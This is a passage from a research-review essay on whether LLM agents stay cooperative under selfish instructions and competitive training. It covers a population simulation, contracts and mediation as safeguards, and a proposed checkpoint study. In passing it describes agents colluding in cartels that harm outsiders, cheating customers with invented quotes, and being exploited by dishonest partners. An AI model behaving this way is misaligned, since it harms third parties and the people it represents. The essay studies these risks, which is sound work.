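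The instructions had a large effect. In a short four-player public goods game, Claude's programs cooperated 68% of the time under the Collective attitude and 8% under the Selfish one, averaged over every possible record of opponents' play. The rates were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini.

The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in groups of 4 or 64. The user then looked at one randomly chosen other user and copied that person's model and attitude with probability

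1 / (1 + exp(own payoff − other's payoff)),

with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. In a public goods group of 64, an agent that always defects earns about 0.34 more on this scale than one that always cooperates. The cooperator's user therefore copies the defector's with a probability of 58%, while the reverse has a probability of 42%. Rare random changes kept every combination of model and attitude in circulation.

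The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in percent. Welfare is 0 at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100 at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40 | 65 | Gemini, Selfish (27) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18 | 57 | GPT, Selfish (38) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56 | 91 | Gemini, Collective (43) |
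| Public goods | 64 | 11 | 4 | GPT, Selfish (65) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9 | 23 | GPT, Selfish (80) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19 | 15 | Claude, Selfish (38) |

With groups of 64, at least 81% of users ended up with the Selfish attitude in every game. Welfare in the collective-risk game was 23%, but this doesn't indicate partial success, because a group of 64 in which everybody always defects would score about 24%.

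Small groups did better. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because chance sometimes fills a group of four with Collective agents, which then earn enough together for others to copy them. But in the public goods game, a contributor got back half of each contribution in a group of four and only about 3% in a group of 64, so the results for that game can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of a weaker incentive to contribute.

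The 56% in the common-pool game is also only slightly above what random copying would produce, which is about half the users with each attitude. Welfare was high mainly because Gemini's programs did well in small groups under either attitude.

A cooperative tendency can become rare if it earns less. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish programs kept welfare fairly high when they played only with one another, while GPT's brought it close to the minimum. Yet in groups of 64, GPT with the Selfish attitude spread to 65% of users, compared with 16% for Gemini with the same attitude. No model changed during the simulation, so assistant training could persist in every model while most users switched to selfish instructions.

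The results hardly changed when each agent played more games per generation. When users responded more strongly to differences in payoff, fewer of them generally ended up with the Collective attitude. But the simulated users cared only about payoffs and could switch models without penalty, and their agents couldn't communicate. The simulation also doesn't include how developers could respond by changing their models. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks, not a precise forecast.

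### What developers could do

Developers control the training, and some evidence suggests they could use it to keep agents cooperative. Advantage Alignment produced agents that reciprocate, and OpenAI's trait training improved behaviour in situations the training had not covered. Changing the reward is also becoming easier. The model that scores replies in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* can apply any written principles a developer supplies without being retrained. A developer could easily add a principle about keeping promises to other agents, although training on it might not work as intended.

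Companies also have commercial reasons to do this. Customers won't trust an agent with their money if they expect it to cheat them, and suppliers may avoid one that is known for inventing competing quotes. A developer whose model represents both buyers and sellers has little to gain from teaching it to exploit the other side.

These incentives work only if somebody notices the difference. In Project Deal, participants hardly noticed that the weaker model got them worse prices. Public rankings don't help much either, since Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks that concerned multi-agent systems among the hundreds on popular leaderboards in April 2026.

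A company's interest in trust also benefits its customers more than it benefits outsiders. Willis and colleagues mention web crawlers that competed to collect training data for language models and knocked some small code-hosting sites offline by overloading them. The sites were not customers of the companies that wanted the data. Developers can make agents considerate towards outsiders too, but they have less commercial reason to do so.

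### Institutions instead of goodwill

An alternative is to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own payoff. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues that the designer of a platform where agents from many companies meet can't assume they have all had the same moral instructions. An instruction to sacrifice payoff may also stop working under stronger optimization. But the designer can change the rules of the interaction. In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediation restored most of the gains from cooperation.

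A forecast based on contracts requires that future agents can recognize and pursue their own interests, but they need not share a disposition with today's assistants. Training for competitive tasks should make that ability more likely, so the same training that undermines a forecast based on goodwill could strengthen this one.

Agents still have to understand the rules. Tewolde suggests that contracts may have worked better than reputation because they state the new incentives explicitly, whereas an agent has to interpret a record of past behaviour. He cautions that the experiments tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. In later experiments, agents received a score for how similar their partner was to them. Similarity can be a reason to cooperate if similar agents tend to make the same choice. The agents generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference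 whether the score came from relevant tests or was arbitrary, so a dishonest partner might be able to exploit them.

Making cooperation stable also creates a risk for outsiders. The theorem behind *CoopEval* applies to any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The three drink sellers in the earlier example would all prefer a price agreement to competition. Their customers are not players, so an enforceable contract could stabilize a cartel just as it could useful cooperation. Tewolde therefore wants evaluators to ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. He also proposes "mechanism cards", which would document what a mechanism requires, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests.

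Institutions have practical requirements too. A contract needs someone who can observe what the agents did and collect the payments. A mediator has to be trustworthy. A reputation is of little use if an agent can discard it by taking a new name. When nobody can check an agent's conduct, such as its description of the condition of used goods, other people still depend on its honesty.

### A study that would support transfer

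Chan and colleagues argued early on for testing language models' cooperativeness before deployment, using many varied scenarios with known incentives. They had crowdworkers and a GPT-3 model write such scenarios, but found it surprisingly hard to get good ones. The researchers rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that people wrote, often because the story described a different game. Paid checkers rejected 264 of the 400 that the model wrote, but the checkers were unreliable, with an estimated false-positive rate of 85% for the prisoner's dilemma.

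On the scenarios that remained, larger instruction-tuned GPT-3 models chose more cooperative and fair options than smaller ones, while size made little difference among models without instruction tuning. Chan and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning played a crucial role, although the models without it may have struggled with the multiple-choice format. Telling a model that an interaction would repeat indefinitely rather than happen once made no significant difference, which suggests that strategic reasoning did not explain the cooperation.

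Researchers could now run a much better test using the public model families listed in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which have separate base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. Two of them have 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest models in *COOPSHIFT*.

Each fine-tuned model must be compared with the base checkpoint it was trained from. In *COOPSHIFT*, the SFT version of SmolLM2 is listed with a different parent from the base checkpoint that Liu and colleagues tested. Pretraining also has stages. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a second stage called midtraining raised one of the 7-billion-parameter base model's aggregate scores from 23.5 to 59.8. The study should therefore include a checkpoint from before midtraining as well as the finished base model.

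To test whether the effect of preference optimization lasts, researchers would take the checkpoints from just before and just after that stage and train three copies of each for the same number of steps. One copy would play a social dilemma for its own score, and another would play it for the players' combined score. The third would earn points on a numerical task without other players, to show what training on numbers does by itself. For the copies trained on their own score, the share of the original effect that survives is

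(C₂ with − C₂ without) / (C₁ with − C₁ without),

where C₁ and C₂ are cooperation rates before and after payoff training, and "with" and "without" refer to preference optimization. If the rates are 70% and 50% before payoff training and 40% and 35% after it, a quarter of the effect survives. When both rates fall to zero, the formula can't show how long the effect lasted, so the researchers should test the copies at several points in training. And if preference optimization did not raise cooperation in the first place, there is no effect to survive.

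All the copies should then play games they have not trained on, with new stories and payoffs that people have checked carefully. Some games should make cooperation pointless, as in the collective-risk game with no risk, to show whether the copies are responding to the stakes or cooperating out of habit. Partners should include unconditional cooperators, defectors, reciprocators and other companies' models. Models that can write working code could also submit their strategies as programs, as in the study by Willis and colleagues. They tested each program against all 5,461 possible records of opponents' play in a four-player game of seven rounds.

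Some of the games should also include outsiders who lose when the players cooperate, such as the customers of a cartel. Researchers should report the outsiders' losses separately from the players' total payoff and how the players divide it. Otherwise a model that colludes reliably would get the same score as one that cooperates without hurting anyone.

The results would support the view that cooperative behaviour carries over to competitive agents if the copies with preference optimization still cooperated more than the copies without it after both groups were trained to maximize their own scores. The difference would have to hold across unfamiliar games and different partners, without greater harm to outsiders. If this training made the two groups behave alike, testing today's assistants would be a poor way to predict how competitive agents behave. Companies would then have to test the agents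 after the competitive training, before giving them real money to spend.
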